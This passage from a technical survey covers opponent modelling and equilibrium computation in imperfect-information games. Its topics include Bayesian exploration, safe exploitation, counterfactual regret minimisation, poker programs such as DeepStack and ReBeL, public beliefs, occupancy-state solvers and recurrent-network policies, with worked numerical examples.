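the expected return averaged over the prior. Since π gives an action for every history, this maximum already counts what player 1 will learn and how it will react. To compute it, we can add the opponent's policy to the hidden state, which becomes (s, h′, π′). The last component never changes, and player 1's belief about it is the posterior above.

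For example, suppose that in the peeking game player 2 is equally likely to be somebody who always hides rock or somebody who tosses a fair coin. The overall probability of rock is then 3/4. According to the table of best plans, player 1 should peek, show paper after "rock", and peek again after "scissors". This earns 0.655 on average, compared with 0.61 for the equilibrium policy.

The best plan here depends only on the figure of 3/4, so it would be the same against a single opponent who hides rock with probability 3/4. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) states the general result that a policy's expected payoff against a distribution over opponent policies equals its payoff against the mean of that distribution.

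In a longer game, one has to take that mean carefully, because the opponent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, so its early actions are evidence about its later ones. By Kuhn's theorem, this mixture is equivalent to a single policy whose later moves depend on its earlier ones. If we treat 100 games as one long game, the unknown opponent becomes a known one whose play in game 60 is correlated with its play in game 1, and player 1 can exploit that correlation.

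In repeated peeking games, a player gives up nothing to learn about the opponent, because both players see the item at the end of each game. If scissors ever turns up, player 2 must be the coin-tosser, whatever player 1 did. But in poker, a player who folds does not see the other's cards.

### Paying to see a card

A small card game shows the loss this causes. In each hand, both players put in one coin. Player 1 always holds the middle card, and player 2 gets the high or the low card with equal chance. Player 2 either bets another coin or gives up its first one without showing its card. After a bet, player 1 can fold and lose one coin, or call, in which case both players show their cards and player 1 wins or loses two coins.

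Player 1's prior assigns probability 0.9 to an honest player 2, who bets on the high card and gives up on the low one, and probability 0.1 to a bluffer, who always bets.

Suppose player 2 bets. The probability of holding the high card and betting was 0.5, since both types bet with it, and the probability of holding the low card and betting was 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Given the bet, the probability of a low card is therefore 0.05/0.55 = 1/11. Calling earns 2 × 1/11 − 2 × 10/11 = −18/11 on average, which is 7/11 worse than folding. If this is the last hand, player 1 should fold.

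If n more hands will follow, a call might pay for itself later. If player 2 shows a low card, it is certainly the bluffer, and from then on calling every bet earns 0 on average instead of −1. Compare two plans:

- never call;
- call once, and call every later bet only if player 2 showed a low card.

Calling once costs 7/11 of a coin now and gains n/11 later on average, where n is the number of hands left, so it beats never calling if n is more than seven. With 20 hands left, it is better by 13/11, or about 1.18 coins.

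Calling once is still not Bayes-optimal, because player 1 can also learn by folding. The bluffer bets on every hand and the honest player on only half of them, so each consecutive bet doubles the odds that player 2 is a bluffer. The probability rises to 0.18 after one bet, then to 0.31, 0.47 and 0.64. A call is profitable in itself once this probability passes 1/2. The best policy, found by solving the Bellman equation backwards from the last hand, is to fold to the first three bets and then call every bet unless player 2 gives up a hand, which would prove it honest. With 20 hands to come after the first bet, this policy is worth 3.07 coins more than never calling, and player 1 never makes a call that it expects to be worse than folding.

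Player 1 has to pay to learn the opponent's type if the two types look the same to it. This happens if the bluffer is replaced with a reversed player, who bets on the low card and gives up on the high one. Both types then bet on half of the hands, so player 1 learns nothing by watching, however long it watches.

After a bet, the probability of a low card is 0.1, and calling earns −1.6 on average, 0.6 worse than folding. But one call reveals whether player 2 is the reversed player. If so, player 1 will win 2 instead of losing 1 on every later bet, which is worth 1.5 per hand. With n hands remaining after the first bet, calling it gains 0.1 × 1.5n − 0.6, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to call the first bet if n is more than four, and otherwise never call. A player who always picks the best reply for the present hand, given its current belief, will fold every time, because its belief never changes.

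David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch had studied this kind of exploration in the 1990s, against opponents who remember past play. In *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998), they gave their player a "mixed opponent model", a probability distribution over possible models of the opponent. The player looks ahead and judges each action by its effect on long-run reward, including the value of what the action reveals. In earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, reported in *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), they found that exploration significantly improved a player that learns models of its rivals.

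When an opponent remembers past play, testing it can change its later behaviour, a danger that the card games lack. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player gets 0. The opponent either always cooperates, or cooperates until player 1 first defects and then defects forever. Player 1 can tell these two types apart only by defecting.

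Over ten rounds, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 32 against either opponent. Defecting from the start earns 50 against the one who always cooperates and 14 against the unforgiving one. Defecting from the start is better only if the probability of facing the one who always cooperates is above 1/2, and a longer series doesn't lower this threshold. In the card games a wrong guess lost player 1 one hand, but here it lowers player 1's payoff over the rounds that are left.

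### Learning an opponent's policy in poker

In *Bayes' Bluff* (2005), Southey, Bowling and colleagues applied the posterior over opponent policies to poker. When a hand ends in a showdown, in which both players reveal their cards, the likelihood of the hand is the product of the probabilities of the opponent's actions, given the opponent's cards. When a hand ends in a fold, player 1 sums this product over all the cards the opponent might have held. Southey and colleagues assume that the opponent's policy is fixed, which they call unrealistic.

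Computing the exact best response to the posterior is too expensive except in tiny games, so the program draws 1,000 policies from the prior before play and keeps track of the posterior probability of each one. Southey and colleagues compared three replies:

- the Bayesian best response, which maximises the expected payoff against the whole weighted set;
- the best response to the single most probable policy;
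- Thompson's response, which draws one policy at random according to the posterior and plays the best response to it.

All three responses are chosen for the next hand only, so none is Bayes-optimal over a match. Against the opponents in the second card game, the first two would always fold. On a tenth of the hands, Thompson's response would play as if against the reversed player and would call if player 2 bet, so it would take 20 hands on average to make its first call. It explores at random, without calculating whether the information is worth the expected loss from calling.

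Southey and colleagues tested the replies in 200-hand matches of Leduc hold'em, a game they designed for research, with six cards and two betting rounds. Against opponents drawn from the prior, which they acknowledge is the best case for a Bayesian player, all three replies won more than either an equilibrium player or a program that models its opponent by counting frequencies. In full Texas hold'em, they used a prior with ten parameters chosen by an expert, and Thompson's response did only about as well as the frequency counter, with a small advantage late in the match.

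The frequency counter could estimate that its opponent always had the winning card, and would then fold so often that it got no evidence to the contrary. A prior keeps a few early hands from producing such an extreme estimate.

In fewer than 20 hands, nearly all of the posterior probability settled on one of the 1,000 sampled policies, which need not be close to the truth. Ganzfried gives an example in rock-paper-scissors. The opponent plays uniformly at random, and the program has three sampled policies:

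| Sampled policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

The opponent's policy is an equal mixture of the three. But over a long series the opponent plays each item about equally often, so the policy whose probabilities have the largest product fits best, and its posterior probability goes to 1 even though it is the wrong model. The error is harmless here, since every reply earns 0 against a uniform opponent, but in a larger game it could lead to a bad reply.

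Ganzfried instead searches all policies, written in sequence form, for the one with the highest posterior probability. The logarithm of the posterior is concave, so a gradient method can't get stuck at a local peak that isn't the global one. Ganzfried proves that the resulting model converges to the opponent's true policy.

This can hold only if player 1 can eventually tell the possible policies apart from the observations, which may not be possible in poker. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, calls opponents with the same visible behaviour but different private behaviour "public twins". The honest and reversed players are public twins to anyone who always folds. Using only the hands that reach a showdown also biases player 1's estimates. If folding to a bet ends the hand and calling it leads to a showdown, the hands in which player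 1 sees the opponent's card contain no folds. The estimated probability of folding with that card goes to 0 however often the opponent really folds, and player 1 becomes more confident in this wrong estimate as more hands are played.

### Opponents that the prior leaves out

So far, the prior has included the true opponent. It may not, either because player 1 guessed badly or because the opponent is watching player 1 too. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) treats inaccurate models and deceptive opponents as separate dangers that a method must handle together.

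In the first card game, player 2 can easily mislead player 1 by bluffing until player 1 calls and sees a low card. Player 1 is then certain that it faces the bluffer and calls every bet, and player 2 starts betting only on the high card. The called bluff loses 2 coins, one more than player 2 would have lost by giving up. Player 2 gets that coin back the first time player 1 calls a high card, and gains another on every such call after that.

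When player 2 next gives up a hand, neither type in player 1's prior fits the history. The bluffer never gives up a hand, and the honest player would never have shown a low card after a bet. Bayes' rule now divides zero by zero, so player 1 has no posterior to act on.

A best response to one opponent can lose to another, even without any deceit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, estimated the policies of seven Texas hold'em programs, typically from five million hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each. They measured results in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. Each response beat the program it was built for, by 33 to 2,170. The program that lost 2,170 was weak enough that a near-equilibrium player beat it by 93, but the responses built for the other six programs all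 lost to it.

Their remedy is the restricted Nash response. Suppose player 1 has a model of player 2. In a modified game, player 2 must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise choose any policy. The restricted Nash response is player 1's policy in an equilibrium of this game. If p is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium policy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

Let ε be the exploitability of the resulting policy, the most that a perfect opponent can gain against it compared with equilibrium play. Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with exploitability ε or less earns more against the model. Let v be the value of the original game to player 1. When player 2 is free, it does as much damage as it can, so player 1 earns

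p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (v − ε).

A policy that is no more exploitable than the restricted Nash response earns at least v − ε against the free player 2. If it also earned more against the model, it would earn more in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is a best response there.

In the contest without peeks, suppose player 1 models player 2 as the coin-tosser and shows rock with probability x, which is at least 2/3, and paper otherwise. Player 1 earns x/2 against the coin-tosser and 1 − x in the worst case, when player 2 always hides rock. As x rises from its equilibrium value of 2/3, player 1 gains 0.05 against the coin-tosser for every 0.1 it loses in the worst case. If player 1 accepts an exploitability of 0.1, its best choice is x = 0.767, which earns 0.383 against the coin-tosser and 0.233 in the worst case.

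The trade-off is better in poker. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that ε was about 100 for each of the seven programs. The restricted reply to one of the stronger programs earned 85 against that program, down from 137 for the unrestricted best response, and most of the seven replies now beat most of the other programs too. Averaged over the seven programs and the near-equilibrium player, the restricted replies earned between 43 and 78, while the near-equilibrium player earned 56. A restricted reply to the wrong opponent is therefore much safer than a best response but no better on the whole than equilibrium play. The gain comes from choosing the right reply. When Johanson and colleagues let an algorithm choose among four restricted replies during a match, the algorithm beat two programs from outside the set by more than the near-equilibrium player did.

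### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response can lose up to ε in every hand, as long as the opponent keeps exploiting it. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, set the stricter requirement that the player's expected total over the whole series be at least what equilibrium play guarantees, whatever the opponent does. Earlier work had conjectured that no method could exploit an opponent under this condition, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023).

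A player can exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game on average when the opponent makes what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even against an equilibrium policy. Suppose that in the contest without peeks player 2 may again hide the steel plate, which loses a point to rock or paper. Player 1's equilibrium policy shows rock or paper, so it earns 1 against the plate instead of the usual 1/3. Player 1 is now 2/3 ahead of its guarantee and can risk that much. For example, it could show rock in both of the next two games, giving up 1/3 each time in the worst case, and still be sure of the value of the game on average over the series. In poker, where a fold can hide the evidence of a gift, player 1 would have to count the smallest gift consistent with what it saw.

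The coin-tosser gives no gifts, because the equilibrium policy earns 1/3 whether player 2 hides rock or scissors. A strictly safe player must therefore always play the equilibrium policy against it and give up the extra 1/6 per game. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) relaxes strict safety slightly. Its method, which builds on the theory of regret, limits the expected loss over a whole series to a small constant and can still profit from weak opponents.

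These guarantees come from the way a method constructs its policies. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compute the worst case of each finished policy before playing it, and discard the policy if its exploitability is over a set limit. A bad model of the opponent can then reduce the profit, but the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the policy and adapts to it. Against one opponent in Leduc hold'em, a restricted response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. Choosing at random between equilibrium play and the best response to the model had an exploitability nearly 14 times the limit. The check requires a complete search of the game for the best counter-policy, so it suits games small enough to solve.

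Training a network to balance exploitation against equilibrium play gives no comparable guarantee. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, trained one to predict and exploit opponents in Leduc hold'em, keeping it closer to equilibrium play against stronger opponents. Against twelve opponents not used in training, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than equilibrium play did (a big blind is a standard bet size). Most of this gain came from one extremely aggressive opponent, and the average gain against the other eleven was about 0.04. Against an equilibrium player, it did 0.05 worse than equilibrium play.

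Guo applies the safety condition to exploration. The player may call to see a card, but only as part of a policy whose worst case stays within a set distance of the equilibrium guarantee. A linear program calculates how often the player can reach the decision it wants to observe. Reaching that decision more often reduces the number of hands needed for a given accuracy. Allowing a larger worst-case loss never lowers this rate, but each equal increase in the allowed loss raises the rate by no more than the previous one did. In a simulation of a million hands against an opponent who folds too much in the last betting round, Guo's method raised the guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692.

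A player can sometimes explore without giving up any of the equilibrium guarantee. In the small card game, an equilibrium player calls two bets out of three, because calling less often would invite bluffs. It therefore sees player 2's card regularly and would soon tell the honest player from the reversed one. Never calling can lose a whole coin per hand to a bluffer, whereas equilibrium play would lose at most a third of a coin on average, so never calling is less cautious than it looks against a mostly honest opponent.

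## 2007 to 2025: equilibrium play needs beliefs that both players share

In the small card game, an equilibrium player calls two bets out of three. This rate depends on how player 2 would react to a different one. The player's belief about player 2's card can't explain the rate, because in equilibrium player 2 has a low card with probability 1/4 when it bets, so calling and folding both lose one coin on average.

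Between 2007 and 2025, researchers found ways to compute mixtures like this in games far too large to solve with a single linear program. One method works on each information set separately. Others start from a belief that both players could calculate.

### What a private belief leaves out

Suppose player 1 gets exactly one free peek in the peeking game. These are its three sensible plans and their average payoffs.

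| Player 1's plan | Player 2 hid rock | Player 2 hid scissors |
|---|---|---|
| Always show rock | 0 | 1 |
| Show what beats the reading | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Always show paper | 1 | −1 |

If player 2 kept hiding rock with probability 2/3, as it does without peeks, player 1 would show the move that beats the reading and earn 0.73. Player 2 does better by hiding rock with probability 1/3, because player 1 can then earn at most 2/3, which the first two plans both achieve.

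After the reading "scissors", player 1 believes the item is rock with probability 1/9 and should show rock. After the reading "rock", the probability is 2/3. Showing rock and showing paper then both earn 1/3, so this belief gives player 1 no reason to prefer either one or any mixture of them.

Yet only one mixture gives player 1 the highest average it can guarantee. If player 1 shows paper with probability y after "rock", and rock otherwise, it earns 0.8y on average when player 2 hides rock and 1 − 0.4y when player 2 hides scissors. These are equal at y = 5/6, where both are 2/3. If player 1 always shows paper after "rock", player 2 can limit it to 0.6 by always hiding scissors, and if player 1 always shows rock, player 2 can limit it to 0 by always hiding rock.

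A POMDP includes the starting probabilities, but here player 2 chooses them, and its choice depends on what player 1 will do after peeking. Even with the right starting probabilities, the belief does not determine the mixture.

The lookahead that chess programs use fails because of the same gap. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double whenever either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium each player chooses rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2, and all three actions are worth 0. A program that looks one move ahead gets only these three zeros and cannot recover the probabilities from them. The value of an action in such a game can depend on how often the player takes it.

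### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Two copies of a program play each other repeatedly, and each adjusts its decisions after every round.

The regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned so far by always taking it. CFR keeps a separate running total for each action at each information set. After every round, the total for action a at information set I grows by

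Σ (probability that player 2 and chance lead to h) × (value of taking a at h − value of the current policy at h),

where the sum is over the nodes h in I. The values assume that both copies follow their current policies afterwards. The formula leaves out player 1's own probability of getting to I, as if player 1 had been trying to get there, which is why the regret is "counterfactual". In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, it chooses uniformly.

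This example uses the game with one free peek and leaves out showing scissors, which is never a good idea. In round 1 both players choose evenly between their options. For the reading "rock", the two nodes have weights 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the item is rock and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it is scissors. Showing paper is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, showing rock is worth 0.1, and the current mixture is worth 0.2. Paper's regret is therefore +0.1 and rock's is −0.1, so in round 2 player 1 always shows paper after "rock". Player 2 lost 0.5 on average by hiding rock and nothing by hiding scissors, so it switches to scissors. Paper now does badly. Rock's total regret rises to 0.3 while paper's stays at 0.1, so in round 3 player 1 shows paper only a quarter of the time after "rock".

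| Round | Player 2 hides rock | Player 1 shows paper after "rock" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The policies keep swinging, but their averages approach 1/3 and 5/6 in the long run. After five rounds, the averages are 0.4 and 0.35.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved this in two steps. A player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of its positive regrets at its information sets, so regret can be minimized separately at each set. Choosing actions in proportion to their positive regret then keeps the average regret at or below a constant divided by the square root of the number of rounds. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from its average policy.

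CFR never computes a belief about which policy the opponent is using. It weights the nodes by the other copy's current policy, which it has because it runs both copies. The bound on regret holds for any sequence of opponent policies. CFR outputs a table of action probabilities with one row per information set. In the example, the 5/6 comes from how player 2 reacts when player 1 shows paper too often or too rarely.

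Two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has just under 10¹⁸ states, and earlier methods had handled about 10¹⁰. Zinkevich and colleagues reduced the game to about 1.65 × 10¹² states by sorting cards into ten groups of similar strength in each betting round. Their algorithm sampled one deal per iteration, so each iteration visited only 18,496 states, and it ran two billion iterations in less than 14 days on four processors. A perfect opponent restricted to the same groups could win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting policy.

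An opponent who does not group cards can win much more. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) tested four no-limit poker programs that had solved a simplified game in advance. All four could lose more than three big blinds per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

Chess programs analyse the position on the board and ignore the rest of the game, so they do not need to simplify all of it. To do the same in poker, a program needs an equivalent of the board position.

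### What everybody knows

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, found such a shared belief for teams. Suppose two partners each see a shared signal and a private one, each signal has two possible values, and each partner then chooses between two actions. Each partner can see four combinations of signals, so each has 2⁴ = 16 plans, and the pair has 16 × 16 = 256.

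An imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared signal gives each partner a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each value of the private signal. Each partner has four possible prescriptions, so the coordinator compares 16 pairs for each value of the shared signal, or 32 in total instead of 256. This excludes no plans, because every plan for the pair is also a plan for the coordinator. Over many steps the coordinator faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the partners' private information, so the methods of the 1960s and 1970s apply.

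Partners don't need an actual coordinator, because they can work out its choices before play and follow them. This doesn't work for opponents, since neither will let somebody else choose its prescription. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) extended the idea to games by turning a game in which the players know different things into an equivalent one in which they know the same things. Under certain conditions, one can then find equilibria by working backwards and solving a one-step Bayesian game, of the kind Harsanyi introduced, at every stage.

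Brown and colleagues explain the equivalent game with a card example. In the original game, each player gets one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In the equivalent game, only a referee sees the cards. On its turn, a player announces the probability of each action for each card it might hold, 156 numbers in all, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Everybody hears the announcement and sees the action, so everybody can update the probabilities of both players' cards by Bayes' rule. The two games are strategically identical, but the second has no private information. Its position is the public record plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player.

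These probabilities are the public belief, and they depend on policies as well as on events. In the original peeking game, with two peeks at 0.1 each, player 2 can see how many times player 1 peeks but not the readings. In equilibrium player 2 hides rock with probability 5/9, and player 1 takes a second peek only if the first reading was "rock". An outside observer who knows both policies and sees a second peek can infer that the first reading was "rock", and raises the probability of rock from 5/9 to 5/6. If player 1's policy were to peek again only after "scissors", a second peek would lower the probability to 5/21.

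In equilibrium analysis, it is harmless to assume that every player knows all the policies, but a real opponent does not announce its policy. A program that uses public beliefs has to work without knowing the opponent's policy.

### Splitting each observation in two

Kovařík and colleagues define a factored-observation stochastic game as a POSG whose observations have a private part and a public part. The public part contains only common knowledge.

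A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Kovařík and colleagues note that it can be difficult to work out from the players' separate knowledge whether a fact is common knowledge. You may know that a friend would gladly collect you from the airport, and the friend may know that you would be glad of it, but unless you have talked about it you should probably take a taxi. Public facts are easier because the way players learn them makes them common knowledge. Kuhn's trees don't record which facts are public, and one cannot always recover this afterwards.

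The split allows a program to break the game into smaller games. In an example from Brown and colleagues, two players each roll two dice and hide one of them. Player 1 shows a 4, and player 2 shows a 6 and hides a 5. Player 2 knows that player 1's hidden die has one of six values. But player 2 can't plan with these six cases alone, because player 1 doesn't know about the 5 and will act as if player 2's hidden die could have any value. Player 2 has to consider all 36 combinations of hidden dice. Reasoning further about what the other player thinks adds no more cases, so a roll in which player 1 shows a 2 belongs to a separate problem.

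Each public record therefore starts its own subgame, which a program can solve without solving the subgames that follow other records. The subgames are still connected, because their starting probabilities depend on how both players acted earlier. In Brown and colleagues' terms, a public record has no definite value until it is combined with a public belief, which gives it a unique value in a zero-sum game.

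Horák and Bošanský (2019), in *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, studied games that are particularly easy to split up. Each player sees its own private state and learns about the opponent's state only from public signals. Each can therefore work out exactly what the other believes, so no hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs builds up. With a single player, the value function is convex because information can only help that player. Here, each player's information helps that player and hurts the other, so the value of the game is convex in player 1's belief and concave in player 2's.

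Their algorithm can solve games with no fixed end and hundreds of states. In one, a guard patrols a network of sites while an intruder, who sees the guard only at some of them, decides where to attack. When attacks took three steps, the algorithm solved 97 of 100 random networks in under 20 minutes. Laser tag on a 4 × 4 grid with three obstacles was harder. After five hours, the algorithm had not finished 16 of 20 layouts, though the remaining gap between its upper and lower bounds on the value averaged about 10%.

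### Searching from a public belief

DeepStack, the poker program of Moravčík and colleagues, chooses each action by solving a new subgame that starts from the current public record. Solving it naively would run into the problem from the free-peek game. Suppose player 1 has forgotten its policy, has just seen the reading "rock", and solves the rest of the game assuming that player 2 hid rock with probability 1/3. Any mixture of rock and paper is then a correct solution, including always showing paper, which player 2 can exploit.

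DeepStack avoids this by storing two lists of numbers. The first is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. The second is a limit on how much the opponent should be able to earn with each possible hand. The program then searches for a policy that keeps the opponent within all the limits at once.

In the free-peek game, player 2 earns −2/3 in equilibrium whichever item it hides, so player 1 must earn at least 2/3 against each item. Against rock this requires 0.8y ≥ 2/3, so y ≥ 5/6. Against scissors it requires 1 − 0.4y ≥ 2/3, so y ≤ 5/6. Together these give y = 5/6, without any assumption about how often player 2 hides rock. DeepStack likewise never tracks the opponent's range. It keeps limits on what the opponent can earn and replaces them after its own actions and after new cards, using values from the last subgame it solved. The limits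 stay the same when the opponent acts.

Solving to the end of a poker hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the rest. The networks take the public cards, the pot size and both players' ranges, and return a value for every hand each player might hold, whereas a chess program's estimate is one number for one position. The networks need the ranges because a hand's value depends on what both players are likely to have. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on about 11 million random poker situations they had already solved.

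The depth limit cuts the number of decision points from 10¹⁶⁰ to at most 10¹⁷. Considering only a few bet sizes cuts it to about 10⁷, few enough to solve in less than five seconds on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is the networks' largest error, T is the number of rounds of CFR, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The proof covers the depth limit but not the restriction to a few bet sizes. In a study of 44,000 hands, DeepStack beat professional players of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by a statistically significant margin.

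Training on random situations is inefficient because most of them would never come up. Brown and colleagues compare it to learning Go from boards with stones scattered at random. Their program, ReBeL, trains on public beliefs that arise when it plays itself. It starts from the public belief at the beginning of the game and solves a subgame a few moves deep, using its current value network to estimate values beyond that depth. The solution becomes a training example for the network. ReBeL then picks a public belief at the edge of the subgame and does the same from there.

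In a game without hidden information, ReBeL reduces to an algorithm close to AlphaZero, the program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself. Brown and colleagues proved that ReBeL converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, including games with hidden information. It beat a top professional at the same form of poker that DeepStack played, again by a statistically significant margin, with much less built-in knowledge of poker.

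### Exact solutions for small games

Poker has many public events because every bet is public. But if two players act in secret and see only private signals, the only public information is the time, so there is only one subgame at each step. Working backwards through such a game requires the probabilities of the players' complete histories.

These probabilities are called an occupancy state. For every pair of histories, one for each player, the occupancy state gives the probability that the players have them, given both policies so far. After the free peek, it has four entries:

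| | Player 1 read "rock" | Player 1 read "scissors" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 hid rock | 4/15 | 1/15 |
| Player 2 hid scissors | 2/15 | 8/15 |

Neither player can see this table, because neither is sure of the other's policy. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022), in *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, proved that a recursion like Shapley's holds anyway. Let a decision rule be one step of a policy, giving action probabilities for every history at that step. Without discounting, the value of an occupancy state σ is

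V(σ) = max over d₁ min over d₂ [ r(σ, d₁, d₂) + V(T(σ, d₁, d₂)) ],

where d₁ and d₂ are the players' decision rules and r is the expected reward. T gives the next occupancy state, which follows with certainty because all the chance is already in the probabilities.

There are infinitely many occupancy states, so the algorithm has to apply its results at one to others nearby. Delage and colleagues proved that the value is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it cannot change faster than a fixed rate. Without discounting, this maximum rate is half the number of steps left times the difference between the highest and lowest reward. With one step left and rewards between −1 and 1, two occupancy states whose entries differ by 0.1 in total have values at most 0.1 apart.

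The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every occupancy state. It plays through the game with each side choosing optimistically, then works backward to tighten the bounds at the occupancy states it visited, and repeats this until the bounds at the start are close enough. Combining the best decision rule for each step could produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit, since "always show paper after 'rock'" is a best rule for the occupancy state above. The algorithm therefore stores whole strategies for the rest of the game, each with a guarantee, and mixes them.

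Delage and colleagues tested the new algorithm on games with two to four states, two to four actions and up to three observations per player. On a competitive version of the tiger problem, which has two states, it solved the two-step game to within 1% in six seconds, but its error on the four-step game was still 4.8% after an hour. The sequence-form linear program found an exact solution to the four-step game in 14 minutes. That program and CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, were usually quicker when they could finish. On the five-step and six-step versions of a recycling-robot problem, only the new algorithm returned an answer within an hour, with errors of 11% and 46%.

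Lipschitz continuity gives only weak bounds on the value, because they widen with distance at the same rate in every direction. Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs* that the value is also convex when the occupancy state is written in a suitable form. Their result covers zero-sum games, cooperative games, and games in which one player commits to a policy first.

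In November 2025, Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues argued in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* that earlier conversions to a fully observed game did not preserve the equilibria, because they relied on a planner who sees the occupancy state or on players who publicly commit to their policies. Their conversion gives each player an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state that is possible given that player's own decision rules, whatever the opponent has done.

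After the free peek, player 1's occupancy set contains a table like the one above for each probability with which player 2 might have hidden rock. Player 1 judges each decision rule by its worst result over the set. Showing paper with probability y after "rock" guarantees the smaller of 0.8y and 1 − 0.4y, which is largest at y = 5/6. Player 1 could not derive this mixture from a single belief and has to consider all of them at once.

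Escudie and colleagues also proved a stronger continuity result. Once player 1's plan for the rest of the game is fixed, player 2 can choose its reply separately for each of its own histories, and the value of each reply is a linear function of player 2's belief at that history. The value of an occupancy state is therefore found by taking the minimum over a finite set of linear functions at each of player 2's histories, averaging these minima, and maximizing the average over a collection of such sets. An algorithm can use these functions to apply what it learns at one occupancy state to others, without a penalty that grows with the distance between them. Their algorithm works on a finite sample of beliefs, and its exploitability is at most a constant times the largest distance from any reachable belief to the sample.

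Each method had two hours, and the table shows the exploitability of the resulting policy. For the new algorithm, it shows the best of three variants. The broadcast game is the channel problem from 2004, except that the second node tries to stop messages getting through.

| Game | Steps | Escudie and colleagues | Delage and colleagues | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
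| Matching pennies | 7 | 0.04 | Out of time | 0.06 |
| Competitive tiger | 4 | 0.00 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Competitive tiger | 7 | 0.02 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 0.02 | Out of time | Out of memory |
| Broadcast channel | 7 | 0.00 | Out of time | Out of memory |

CFR+ remains competitive on matching pennies, where the players observe nothing and so have few histories. The new algorithm still returned values for all five benchmark games it ran at ten steps, but calculating the exploitability of its policies took too long. Some variants run faster by discarding functions and sample points, but discarding both can invalidate the guarantee. On four-step pursuit games, exploitability ranged from 0 to 95 depending on the variant and the layout.

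## 2015 to 2026: recurrent networks as a summary of the history

Exact methods must handle every history that can arise. On the competitive tiger problem, which has only two hidden states, CFR+ ran out of memory at four steps. A recurrent neural network avoids listing histories by carrying a fixed-size vector, the recurrent state, from step to step and choosing each action based on that vector.

A vector of fixed size cannot hold a long history in full, so the network has to drop some of it, and what it keeps depends on training. Researchers have compared trained networks with exact beliefs on small one-player problems. In large two-player games nobody can compute these beliefs, so the evidence is mostly match results.

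### A memory of fixed size

Call the recurrent state mₜ. After each action and observation the network computes

mₜ = g(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

and its policy is π(a | hₜ) = f(a, mₜ). Both g and f are neural networks. Their weights stay the same during a game, so anything the player learns while playing has to go into m.

Training changes the weights between games. In the policy gradient method, the network plays a batch of games, and the training program estimates for each action whether the return was better or worse than expected. It then adjusts the weights to make better actions more likely and worse actions less likely. The action at step 10 depends on m₁₀, which comes from applying g ten times, so the program traces the effect of each weight back through all ten applications, a method called backpropagation through time. This lets the result of a decision at step 10 change what the network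 stores at step 2.

In an early example from 2015, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone added a recurrent layer to the deep Q-network. The original network had learned to play Atari games by estimating the return of each action from the last four screen images. The recurrent version received one image at a time and did about as well, even when the screen blanked out at random. During training it had no consistent advantage over stacking recent images, but it adapted better when image quality changed afterwards.

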